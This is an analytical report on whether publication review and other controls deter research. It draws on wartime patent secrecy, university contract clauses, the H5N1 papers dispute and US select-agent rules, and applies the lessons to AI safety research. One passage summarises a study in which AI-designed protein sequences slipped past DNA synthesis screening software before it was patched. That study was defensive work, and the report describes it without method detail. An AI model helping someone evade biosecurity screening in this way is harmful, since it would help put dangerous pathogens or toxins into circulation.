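Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used wartime archives to identify about three quarters of the secret applications and linked them to records of patents granted between 1920 and 1979. Simply comparing each firm's patenting before and after its first secrecy order would have made secrecy seem to increase patenting, because a firm receives an order only when it applies for a patent, and firms that apply once are likely to apply again around the same time.

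He instead compared firms by the share of their wartime patent applications that officials had made secret. Every firm in the main comparison had patented before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order. This avoids comparing radar companies with firms such as furniture makers, whose applications no official would have thought of making secret.

### Where the affected firms went next

Firms with a higher share of secret applications in a field were less likely to patent in that field after the war. Suppose officials made a quarter of one firm's wartime applications in a field secret and three quarters of another's. Gross's estimates imply that, between the early 1930s and 1946–50, the second firm's chance of filing any patent in the field would fall by about 14 percentage points relative to the first's. The gap was still about 12 points in the late 1950s. Before the war, firms with higher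 and lower shares had followed similar trends.

Small firms, defined as those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, reacted much more strongly. The same difference in secrecy lowered their chance of patenting in the field in 1946–50 by about 34 percentage points. Firms with contracts from the main wartime research agency showed no clear fall in patenting, perhaps because the government bought inventions they could not sell to anyone else.

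Some firms moved to other fields, while others stopped patenting for a time. Small firms and those that had worked in only one field were the most likely to stop. A researcher with a single specialty may be in a similar position if her employer blocks her papers, because she has no second line of work.

Patent records cannot show whether these firms invented less or just stopped applying for patents. The Patent Office could not seize an invention that a firm kept as a trade secret. Gross thinks at least part of the decline was in research, because small firms changed the most, even though large firms are usually quicker to switch from patents to trade secrets.

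Two of Gross's findings are evidence against the possibility that firms left these fields because the war ended and the army stopped buying. The types of technology with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war, and the government's research contractors, the firms closest to the war effort, did not retreat. But officials did not choose at random which inventions to keep secret, so some other difference between the firms could still explain part of the result.

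Even if secrecy caused the whole decline, fear of another order may explain only some of it. The rest may be lasting damage from the orders firms had already received. Those firms had lost years of sales, and may have hired staff and bought equipment for other work in the meantime. They would then have had little reason to return in 1945, even if they were certain of never receiving another order.

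### Effects on later inventions and products

Secrecy also affected people who had never received an order. Gross measured this by counting how often later patents cited the secret ones. Officials chose important inventions, which tend to attract more citations, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading. Gross instead used differences in how long applications stayed secret. Because the orders ended together, an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 stayed secret for months.

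He compared each secret patent with others of the same type and year, leaving out patents from the government's research contractors. By this comparison, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely ever to be cited than those from 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but had not made secret showed no such pattern. Contractors' patents didn't show it either, possibly because contractors could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers.

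The difference was largest among patents filed three or four years after the secret invention and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions. Other inventors eventually caught up, so the ideas were not permanently lost.

His evidence on commercial use came from one company, Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer. He searched its product catalogues for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 and 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. Du Pont may have held back its own inventions or been unable to sell those of other firms.

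The programme also seems to have kept inventions secret. New technical terms from secret patents were no more common than others in books and other patents until 1945, when their use jumped. A reviewer who blocks an AI paper because it would help attackers could cite this as evidence that secrecy can work for several years. But the country was at war, and other security measures were in force.

The Patent Office also saw every application, whoever filed it, but no office sees every AI paper, and an academic can post one online within hours. A single AI company is more like the Patent Office, since a committee there sees every paper. But a wartime firm lost income when the government ordered it to keep an invention secret. An AI company that blocks its own paper may profit from keeping the result to itself, although its researchers lose credit.

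The government still issues secrecy orders, but rarely. It issued 1,171 between 2005 and 2015, about one for every 5,000 applications. At that rate, an inventor has little reason to think about them unless officials watch her field closely.

### Publication clauses in university contracts

In the early 1980s the U.S. government used export rules and a 1981 change to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Several professional societies protested, and a few began a kind of self-censorship, according to Physics Today.

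President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, an agency should classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. This replaced control imposed after the research was done. But the directive still allowed other restrictions under existing laws, which *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* describes as a loophole.

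Agencies kept adding restrictions to contracts for unclassified research. The most common was a Defense Department clause that barred a university from releasing any unclassified information about a project without an official's written approval, which the university had to request at least 45 days before release. Brickley's *Contract conflicts* reports that Duke University used to see about one contract a year that required researchers to submit manuscripts for review, but that such clauses became more of a problem after the attacks of September 2001.

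Two university associations, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), asked 20 universities to record these clauses for about six months. The AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards* reports the results, which cover 2003–04. COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) reports a repeat of the survey at the same universities in the second half of 2007. Both surveys counted limits on publication, limits on foreign researchers, and other restrictions.

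| What the university did | All clauses, 2003–04 | Publication clauses, 2003–04 | All clauses, 2007 | Publication clauses, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the clause | 40 | 29 | 38 | 20 |
| Negotiated different wording | 60 | 46 | 84 | 45 |
| Rejected the award | 15 | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| Had not finished, or other | 23 | 14 | 42 | 19 |
| Total | 138 | 98 | 180 | 91 |

After negotiations, universities rejected about one in ten of the awards with publication clauses. The earlier report's summary mentions 105 publication clauses but gives outcomes for only 98. The surveys do not show how many awards had no such clause, so we cannot work out from them what share of all research was affected. They also do not show whether the scientists found another sponsor for the rejected projects.

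Negotiation took more than a month in 55 of the 74 cases for which the earlier survey recorded its length, and more than three months in 22 of those 55. The AAU/COGR Task Force says that researchers were "often forced" to turn to projects without these difficulties. The delay seems to have pushed them to other topics even where a university might eventually have won the right to publish. The report does not include the number of researchers who changed projects.

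Universities had a legal reason to refuse, separate from credit for publishing. Fundamental research is exempt from export controls only if the university accepts no restrictions on publication. A university that accepted one might need a government licence before a foreign student could join the project. Most of the 20 universities also had formal policies against publication restrictions. Acceptances were concentrated at a few universities. In 2007, all 11 acceptances of the Defense Department clause came from three universities with secure facilities.

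These rejections therefore show how institutions responded to a rule, and may overstate how much individual scientists minded it. Evidence from 2007 does include some cases in which a university accepted a restriction for the first phase of a project, but the researchers themselves declined to continue if it became permanent.

Review can also have an effect when the reviewer cannot block publication. Some clauses only let officials object to a paper, but COGR and AAU report that many universities worried about those too. Universities might feel compelled to comply, since ignoring an objection could put future funding at risk. An AI researcher at a university could feel the same pressure if a company that gives her access to its models asks to see her draft.

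In June 2008 the Defense Department told its staff not to restrict unclassified fundamental research except in rare cases, partly because of the survey, according to AAU. The department has since replaced the clause with a newer version, though universities still warn their staff about it. In July 2026, AAU (2026) objected that proposed federal grant rules would restrict how researchers communicate their findings.

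The main difference between university contracts and AI company review is when people learn about the restriction. A university sees the clause before the work starts and can negotiate or decline the contract, so nobody loses months of work without warning. It can also seek other sponsors, and a team elsewhere can often do similar research with different funding. An AI company's employee usually accepts its publication policy when she takes the job, and may have nowhere else to study its unreleased models. The closest equivalent in AI is an outside researcher negotiating for a grant or for access to a model.

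## What happened when research on dangerous pathogens came under review?

Journals have almost never rejected a paper because it revealed too much about a dangerous pathogen, and there is little evidence that biologists have dropped projects for fear of rejection. Laboratory security rules have had a clearer effect. When the US government extended them to the SARS virus in 2012, many researchers stopped studying it.

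### The dispute over H5N1 bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but the World Health Organization (WHO) put its death rate at 60%. Holtcamp (2012) notes in *One Study, Two Paths* that this rate may be too high because it leaves out infected people who never saw a doctor. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had a similar result. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

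The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, examined both papers before publication. In December 2011 its 23 members voted unanimously to recommend that the journals remove key details and share them only with researchers who needed them. The board could not enforce the recommendation, but the journals and authors agreed to it. *Science* insisted that the government first write a plan for sharing the details with responsible scientists who asked for them.

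In February 2012 a WHO meeting called for full publication. The next month the NSABB considered revised versions of the papers and recommended publishing both, one of them by 12 votes to 6, as Rappert (2014) describes in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* The board said new information had made immediate misuse seem less likely and the public health benefits seem greater. Ken Berns, a board member, gave Holtcamp the more practical reason that there was no good international system for sending the details to the right people, and no agency was willing to run one. Another member complained in a leaked letter that the board had cared less about weighing risks and benefits than about "how to get us out of this difficult situation".

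*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers became far better known than they would have been otherwise, but Kawaoka and Fouchier had to wait months while other scientists publicly argued about whether the work should have been done.

*Nature*'s editors also adopted a general policy that year against redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers. Philip Campbell, the journal's editor, explained the decision to the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), saying he doubted that anyone could keep details confidential once a university or public health laboratory had them. The attempt to restrict two papers had therefore made the editors of a leading journal less willing to restrict later ones.

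During the dispute, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of H5N1 research for 60 days, and later extended the pause to about a year. The pause applied to experiments, not papers, so a fall in new H5N1 studies soon afterwards would not show that researchers feared publication review.

### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law for that, so they turned to export controls meant to stop the spread of weapons. In March 2012 the health minister told parliament that anyone sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union needed a permit, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012).

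Fouchier at first refused to apply. If he had published without a licence, he might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April.

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to challenge the principle that a scientist needs an export licence to publish. A district court sided with the government in 2013. Two years later an appeal court annulled that ruling because Fouchier had received his licence and so the centre had nothing to sue over. The rulings leave open whether other virologists will need a licence to publish.

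Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had helped develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, told Arms Control Law that scientists still assumed they needed an export licence to publish research on dangerous pathogens. He did not know whether anyone would dare to publish without one. He also said that the virologist Ron Fouchier had stopped talking about the disputed details of his results before the first court judgment, which is a chilling effect on what a scientist says about finished work.

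The European rules exempt fundamental research, which gives scientists a reason to describe their work as fundamental. Fouchier described his work that way to the Dutch authorities, though according to van der Bruggen, Fouchier had said elsewhere that he was looking for ways to prevent or treat bird flu. Some scientists in Kempner's study responded to a similar incentive when they removed sensitive words from their grant applications.

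Two lawyers, Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, warned the National Academies committee that stricter export rules might also encourage researchers to skip security review and publish immediately. This is because, under one of the two main sets of American export regulations, unclassified research is generally no longer controlled once its author has made it public.

### What the two laboratories did next

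If Fouchier did not expect his paper to be blocked, that prospect can't have deterred him from starting the project. He had served on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct and believed that his experiments complied with it. Van der Bruggen said that the experiments' success surprised the team. The objections to publication also surprised them, he said, because they had followed all the rules for doing the research.

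Both laboratories stayed in the field after the dispute. In August 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers published a letter in *Nature* proposing similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu virus. In 2014 Kawaoka's laboratory published a study of a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and Rappert called it the latest experiment to cause alarm.

Fouchier and Kawaoka were well-established scientists with large laboratories, so their persistence doesn't show how the dispute affected anyone else. Campbell suggested, without giving examples, that delays and uncertainty about publication and credit might discourage young scientists from entering the field. Comparing how many doctoral students chose to study flu transmission before and after 2012 would be a better test than the two men's later careers, although the pause and later changes in funding would also affect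 those numbers.

### How rarely journals object

In 2003, 32 editors, mostly at American journals, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. Rappert collected figures on what happened next, and the table adds Campbell's count for *Nature*. The Wellcome Trust is a British research funder, so its figures cover grant proposals, not papers.

| Reviewer | Period | Submissions | Singled out for possible misuse | Refused for that reason |
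|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology (ASM) journals | After the 2003 agreement | 16,000 | 3 | Not given |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology | 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| *Nature* | 2015–2016 | Not given | 6 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | To the end of 2006 | Not given | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | Not given | 2 | 0 |

Nature Publishing Group flagged about one submission in 2,600, and the ASM journals about one in 5,300. The Wellcome Trust flagged two proposals after 2009 and rejected both, but on grounds of scientific merit. Rappert found no formal civilian review since 2003 that ultimately concluded that the risks of a piece of research outweighed its benefits.

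Few journals had a policy for such cases. David Resnik, a bioethicist at a US government institute, and his colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals, and 155 responded. Holtcamp reports that 12 of those (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers. Nine (5.8%) had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term.

The ASM now screens papers more systematically than most publishers. *Biorisk Management Case Study* explains that ASM journals automatically search manuscripts for worrying words, including the names of the pathogens the government regulates most strictly, and also review each paper by hand against a set of questions. The sample of 16,000 papers came from the early years of review, so the ASM may flag a larger share today.

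As with AI conferences, counts of refusals leave out papers that authors have trimmed. In 2013, after consulting several US government agencies, researchers who had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence until someone could develop a treatment. The journal agreed to publish the paper without the sequence. This shows that partial publication can work when the dangerous part is easy to separate from the finding. In the H5N1 papers, however, the details that worried the board were also the ones other scientists needed to check or use the result.

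In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an analysis of how terrorists might contaminate the milk supply, although the US health department had asked it not to. The journal argued that the public should know about the danger.

### Why journals flag so few papers

One explanation for the low counts is that few papers are dangerous. Holtcamp describes two checks by investigators at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In one, they read 3,444 progress reports and flagged 2.9% as having possible dual uses. In the other, they flagged 1.6% of 734 laboratory registration documents as possible research of concern. After a closer look, they decided that nobody could readily use the flagged research to harm the public.

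A single paper also seldom adds enough to make withholding it worthwhile. When scientists reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005, they were completing a long series of funded and published studies. Reviewers who saw only the last paper could do little about the knowledge already published. Rappert suggests looking at whole lines of research instead and deciding which to fund.

Rappert finds it remarkable that reviewers flagged so little, even though the US government spent billions of dollars more on biodefence after 2001 and much of that money paid for the kind of research that should raise concern. He also gives an example of how much flagging depends on attention. In 2001 Australian researchers caused alarm with a paper on a modified mousepox virus. They have since said that earlier work by others, and later work of their own, also showed how to make viruses deadlier, but those studies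 attracted little notice.

Some authors and editors may fail to recognise a risk. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) analysed answers from 127 life scientists surveyed at an American university in early 2022. To keep the survey short, they asked different people about different risks. Among students, postdoctoral researchers and staff, the most common answer was that they had never considered the risk of someone misusing information from their laboratory. Only four of the 22 who answered thought about it as often as they believed a typical colleague should. Of those asked, 7% had received training on the subject, although 93% agreed at least slightly that they had an unofficial responsibility to consider it.

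These numbers are small, and few of the people surveyed worked with very dangerous organisms. Greene and colleagues asked respondents how much harm their laboratories could do through carelessness, and 71 of 91 said none or a small amount. Many of them may have been right to spend little time worrying about their papers.

Publication review cannot deter scientists who have never thought about it, so if most biologists are like those in this survey, it will deter very few of them, however strict it is. Specialists in flu or anthrax are more likely to know about review, and theirs are the papers reviewers might stop.

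If researchers were censoring themselves, however, the missing papers would be evidence of deterrence. In 2007 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science surveyed the association's members about the misuse of research. Nearly one in six of those who answered had changed their research because they worried that it could help bioterrorists. The changes included decisions about whether to do the work, whom to do it with and how to communicate it.

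Only 16% of the people contacted completed the whole survey, so the one-in-six figure is probably too high for biologists in general. The respondents also described a fear of terrorism, not of review by journal editors. MIRI's researchers had a similar reason for avoiding certain ideas, and an offer to publish everything would not have reassured them. The survey therefore shows that some biologists hold back, but gives no reason to think publication review is the cause.

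Another explanation, from Rappert, is that reviewers take the benefits of research for granted but want proof of the risks. In practice, they resemble the lenient agency in Immordino and colleagues' model. Editors would struggle to find such proof because they rarely know what terrorists can do or want to do. So even a hazardous paper from an honest author would probably pass.

This evidence makes lenient reviewers and inattentive authors more plausible explanations than widespread fear of refusal. Even if Nature Publishing Group had refused all 28 papers it flagged, an average biologist's risk of refusal would have been about 0.04%, far below the 1.25% that deterred the nearly indifferent researcher in the earlier model. A flu specialist faced a much higher risk and, after what happened in 2012, might reasonably have expected a long delay.

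### Rules about who may keep a pathogen

American biologists have had much more trouble with controls on the research itself. The main controls are the select-agent rules, which cover the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins. Congress strengthened them after the 2001 attacks. Anyone with access to a listed pathogen must pass an FBI records check, and laboratories must meet standards for security, training and record-keeping. In 2012 the government added the SARS virus to the list and imposed stricter requirements for the most dangerous pathogens.

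Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, asked researchers, safety officers, companies and public health laboratories how these rules had hindered their work. They learned that many SARS researchers had closed their programmes and moved to unlisted pathogens when the virus was added to the list. One scientist, who had already worked under the rules on another pathogen, changed topic mainly to avoid the paperwork.

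Another researcher estimated that administration took up 20–25% of his time. A graduate degree involving select agents took one or two years longer than average. Some scientists gave up research on these agents or moved certain experiments to unlisted microbes because they feared fines for mistakes in their records. Others used weakened or related strains, although the results might not apply to the pathogen they wanted to understand.

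Institutions also gave up their registrations to handle select agents, 27 in 2015 and 16 in 2016, leaving 276 registered. The programme's annual reports attribute the withdrawals to changes in research focus, transfers of work to another institution and a wish to reduce administration. Some of the work therefore moved rather than stopped, and some of the withdrawals may have had little to do with the rules.

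Berger and colleagues reported that several universities had recently hired few or no select-agent researchers but had continued to hire people who studied tuberculosis and other unlisted organisms that need similar high-containment laboratories. This suggests that the select-agent rules, rather than the general cost of running such laboratories, discouraged the hiring. But Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people and did not try to estimate how many scientists had changed topic.

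Elizabeth Casman led an analysis of research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the biosecurity laws of 2001 and 2002. The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards. For Ebola, the number fell from 14 to six, while the number for a comparison organism did not change, as Graber reports in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*.

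The total number of papers and authors rose over the same period because the government was spending much more on these pathogens. Someone who counted only papers would have concluded that the rules did no harm. Authors also left anthrax and Ebola research at a faster rate than they left research on the comparison organism, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium.

The fall in papers per dollar may exaggerate how much the rules reduced output. A sudden increase in funding pays for buildings, equipment and newcomers who need time to learn, and papers appear years after the money arrives. *Klebsiella* research presumably had no such increase, so the comparison can't separate the effects of rapid growth and regulation, neither of which depends on whether a journal would accept the results.

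### Reviewing and withholding the money

The H5N1 dispute led the government to intervene earlier in research. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to review the projects they funded on 15 pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of worrying effects. If a researcher and the agency could not agree on a plan to reduce the risk, the agency could ask for voluntary redactions, classify the work or stop funding it. A second policy, released in 2014 and in effect from September 2015, required universities to set up their own committees to identify such projects.

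Most of the institutions that Berger and colleagues consulted already had some form of review, so the 2014 policy cost them little money, but it did take time. At one university, the first reviews were slow because the NIH disagreed about which projects the policy covered. Researchers also resented what they saw as duplicate reviews and the stigma attached to their work. Berger and colleagues thought these burdens might make dual-use research less attractive, but their evidence that people left a topic is much stronger for the select-agent rules than for the 2014 policy.

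In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to transmit. It asked scientists who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government began requiring a special review of such proposals before funding them.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, observed that the debate had by then largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents. Withholding a paper does not prevent an accident, and a promise to publish would not have allowed a laboratory without funding to continue. In 2019 *Science* reported that US officials had approved plans by both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories to resume their H5N1 research. Both researchers were evidently still interested in the work seven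 years after their papers came out.

President Trump issued an executive order on 5 May 2025 that again used funding as the main control. He told agencies to suspend federal money for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, until a new policy was ready. He gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the government's 2024 oversight policy. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. A penalty that large gives researchers good reason to avoid permitted projects that resemble restricted ones, especially while they wait for officials to define what is restricted.

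Any fall in gain-of-function papers after May 2025 would be very weak evidence about whether publication review deters research. Some scientists will have lost their funding, and others may have changed topic for fear of losing it.

### Preprints as a way around journals

A biologist who expects a journal to object to a paper can post it online as a preprint, before peer review. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined how much sensitive material reaches readers this way. They collected 52,713 preprints posted on the server bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025 and used keywords to select 2,361. An AI model, GPT-4.1, then scored the titles and abstracts of the most recent 1,000 from zero to five on 17 criteria.

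The model gave 232 of the 1,000 preprints an average score of at least three on one or more criteria, and 114 reached that score on a criterion for dual-use research of concern. If the other keyword matches scored similarly, the matches that reached three on a dual-use criterion would make up about 0.5% of all the preprints, more than ten times the rate at which Nature Publishing Group singled out papers between 2005 and 2008.

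However, the two rates measure different things. An editor had to decide that a whole paper needed special attention, while the model only judged whether an abstract contained relevant detail. The result also depended heavily on the model used. GPT-4.1 gave the 1,000 preprints an average score of about 1.16 across the criteria, while a second model gave them 0.19. Sharma and colleagues did not have experts check the results on a large scale, and they warn that the scores do not measure whether anyone could use a paper to cause harm.

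They point out that researchers can avoid stricter journals by using preprint servers, but they did not test whether anyone had done so. Many biologists post preprints to share results quickly and then send the same papers to journals, so a test would have to check whether the flagged preprints reached journals less often than similar papers that the model had not flagged. Journals rarely refuse a paper over its risks, so few authors have much reason to avoid them for that reason.

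### Telling the controls apart

The effects of these controls on flu research are difficult to separate because they affected the same laboratories within three years. A scientist who left H5N1 research in 2014 might have been tired of arguments over publication, unable to get a grant or unwilling to go through another project review. Only her own account or records of her plans could show the reason.

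The researchers who stopped studying the SARS virus in 2012 provide a clearer test. The virus was not among the 15 pathogens and toxins in the March 2012 policy, so they were not escaping the new dual-use reviews. Berger and colleagues heard that they stopped because of paperwork and the cost of security, which a guarantee of publication would not have removed.

Publication review delayed the two H5N1 papers, led Fouchier to keep some of his results to himself, and perhaps caused a few redactions. In each case, scientists had already done the research.

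## Can publication be controlled without losing useful safety research?

Publication controls would probably do less harm to useful safety research if researchers could find out early, and reliably, what they would be allowed to publish. Giving researchers credit for restricted papers and letting vetted readers see those papers could also help. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from single cases or from people who had already joined a scheme, so it does not show how many projects studying dangerous capabilities the measures would save.

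### When stopping a project is the aim

Some projects should not go ahead. If a result would be too dangerous to publish, stopping the project at the start has advantages over suppressing the paper at the end. The researchers do not waste months of work, and nobody has to guard a secret that a thief could steal or a departing employee could take with them.

Several people argued for this at a workshop on biological research done by computer, reported in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). One participant said that if there were a 50% chance that a model had designed a virus worse than the most dangerous existing viruses, scientists should abandon the project and not test the design in a laboratory.

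Michael Imperiale, a former member of the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers, told the workshop that "the publication stage is way too late in the process" to stop dangerous work. He said the American Society for Microbiology had asked authors for changes but had never rejected a paper over safety or security. He wanted researchers to learn to recognise security concerns before they begin, partly because an author rejected by one journal can submit to others. That reason applies less to AI companies, which can forbid employees from publishing a paper anywhere.

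The case for stopping research early is weaker when the result would be useful even if unpublished. Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory warned that without laboratory tests, scientists become less able to predict what computer-designed proteins will do. He suggested that government facilities could run the risky experiments under strict controls. An AI company may also need to know whether its model can help someone make a weapon, even if no outsider should learn how. Deterring that research would prevent the method from being published, but it would also leave the company unaware of the danger.

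### What a stopped project might have found

Projects that sound alarming can lead to better defences. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen requests for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI could help people get past this screening.

The team sent AI-designed sequences to four developers of screening software, and the software failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous ones. After the developers patched it, each version missed only a few percent, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* explains that the fix went to DNA synthesis companies around the world. A cautious manager who saw only the proposal might have stopped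 the project, leaving the companies with faulty software until someone else found the problem.

Further research can also show that a danger is smaller than it first seemed. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments with harmless proteins and concluded that current AI tools could not yet reliably redesign a protein to escape detection and still work. Several scientists worked on both this study and the earlier one, so a check by an independent team would be more convincing.

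Restrictions can also leave gaps in knowledge that matter years later. According to the National Academies, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said at the workshop that scientists know too little about the H5N1 virus now circulating in birds and cows, and she linked this to how hard the virus has been to study. But flu researchers also faced funding pauses and project reviews, so publication review can explain only part of the gap.

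### Counting the losses on both sides

Suppose that researchers want to carry out 1,000 projects, and that 20 of these would lead to hazardous papers. Review stops 16 of the 20. Of the 980 harmless projects, 5%, or 49, never begin because of review. Reviewers then wrongly bar 2% of the remaining 931, or about 19, from publication. In total, review prevents 16 hazardous papers and about 68 harmless ones.

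Publication review may still be worthwhile if it loses about four harmless papers for each hazardous one it stops. If an average harmless project does one unit of good, review breaks even when each hazardous paper it stops would have done 68/16 = 4.25 units of harm. This result depends heavily on what we assume about the lost projects.

| Assumption about the harmless projects | Harm per hazardous paper at which review breaks even |
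|---|---|
| Only the 19 barred papers count as losses | 1.2 |
| The deterred researchers do other projects worth 80% as much | 1.8 |
| All 68 projects are a complete loss | 4.25 |
| The 49 deterred projects were five times as valuable as average, and nothing replaced them | 16.5 |

A company that considered only its committee's mistakes would use the first row. The second row is more realistic if researchers move to other safety work. The last row could apply if review mostly deters tests of safeguards, since these tests are close to the forbidden work and likely to reveal faults a developer can fix.

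The harm from a hazardous paper is even harder to estimate. Stopping a paper achieves little if another team would have published the same result a month later. But if the paper would have helped someone start an epidemic, the harm could be thousands of units, more than any loss in the table. A few of the 20 hazardous papers may account for nearly all the harm. A reviewer who stopped 16 but missed the worst one would then have done little good.

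A scheme can be better than no review and still be too strict. Suppose that clearer rules would reduce the number of deterred harmless projects from 49 to 10, but would let two more hazardous papers through. The change would be worthwhile if each hazardous paper does less harm than the loss of about 19 harmless projects. If each does as much harm as the loss of 10, the original scheme is better than no review, and the clearer rules are better still.

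In this example, review deters more than twice as many harmless projects as it mistakenly refuses. Halving the committee's error rate would directly save only nine papers, though it might also make researchers less afraid to start projects.

### Advice or clearance before work starts

In the earlier choice between two projects, the researcher would accept at most a 12.5% risk of being refused publication. A binding early decision raised that limit to 50%, because she could switch projects before doing most of the work.

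Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how Stanford University tried early review with a board called the Ethics and Society Review. An AI institute at the university would not release grant money until applicants had been through the review. Each team wrote a short statement about its project's risks and how it would reduce them, and at least two board members commented on it. The board could advise against funding a project, but the institute made the final decision.

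In its first year the board considered 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. Of these researchers, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. However, among those the board had not asked for a response, 37% said they would go through it again only if they had to.

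Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name specific changes. One engineering team was thinking of making privacy its main research question. Another researcher could not act on the board's comments about data collection because the data had already been collected, so even a review before funding can come too late.

This survey cannot show whether the board deterred anyone. It covered only projects the institute already wanted to fund, so it missed any researcher who stayed away because of the review. A few participants had applied to the programme partly because it included the review, and Bernstein and colleagues had no record of what participants thought about research ethics beforehand.

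The board also dealt mainly with social harms, such as harms to minority groups. It raised dual use in its comments on eight of the 35 small projects, but it did not decide what anyone could publish. A similar board at a company would reduce a researcher's risk of refusal only if the committee that later reviewed her paper had to follow the board's advice.

A binding promise is hard to make because nobody knows what the project will find. One solution is to agree in advance on what will happen for each possible finding. Workshop participants discussed such "if-then" commitments, including an expert review before publication if a model can accurately design a new pathogen. An AI company could promise to publish how often its model gave dangerous help, whatever the number, but reserve the right to withhold the prompts that elicited it. The hypothetical chemistry team would then have known that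 it could publish at least one result.

Early review needs people who can judge risks, and they may be hard to find. The National Academies report that Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds research, said funders are less able to analyse a project's risks than the researchers doing it. Imperiale agreed that researchers know their work best but thought they often overlook its dangers. Early review also takes up researchers' time. At Stanford, applicants found a statement of about a page acceptable, but nearly all of those interviewed said limited time would keep them out of a more demanding process.

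### Narrow written criteria

Written criteria could make mistaken refusals less likely by showing reviewers what to look for. They would also help researchers judge their chances of approval, much as a legal safe harbour would help outside testers.

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer that collaborated on the screening study, said that reviewers had no shared criteria and disagreed widely about whether the draft was safe to publish. He said the most cautious reviewers can have an outsized influence, because authors remove information until everyone is satisfied.

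Suppose that five reviewers judge a paper independently, and each has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless one. If any one reviewer can block publication, a harmless paper has about a 23% chance of being refused. If at least three must object, the chance falls to about 0.1%, but more dangerous papers get through. If each reviewer recognises a hazardous paper 60% of the time, a single veto stops 99% of such papers, while a majority rule stops only 68%. Changing the voting rule therefore reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while good criteria could reduce both.

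Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, had a better experience than Diggans. His company asked outside reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones, and they agreed fairly easily. This is only one example, and his reviewers were considering the release of a model, not a report about a security weakness as Diggans's were.

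Criteria can also be too broad to reassure researchers. *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include technology companies, proposes sorting research into risk levels. One suggested sign of higher risk is a "significant advance in a contentious domain", which would describe almost any important paper on dangerous capabilities. The white paper says that such research needs more scrutiny and is not necessarily a problem, but a nervous researcher might miss that distinction. A narrower rule could cover only working methods of bypassing safeguards that the developer has not yet fixed.

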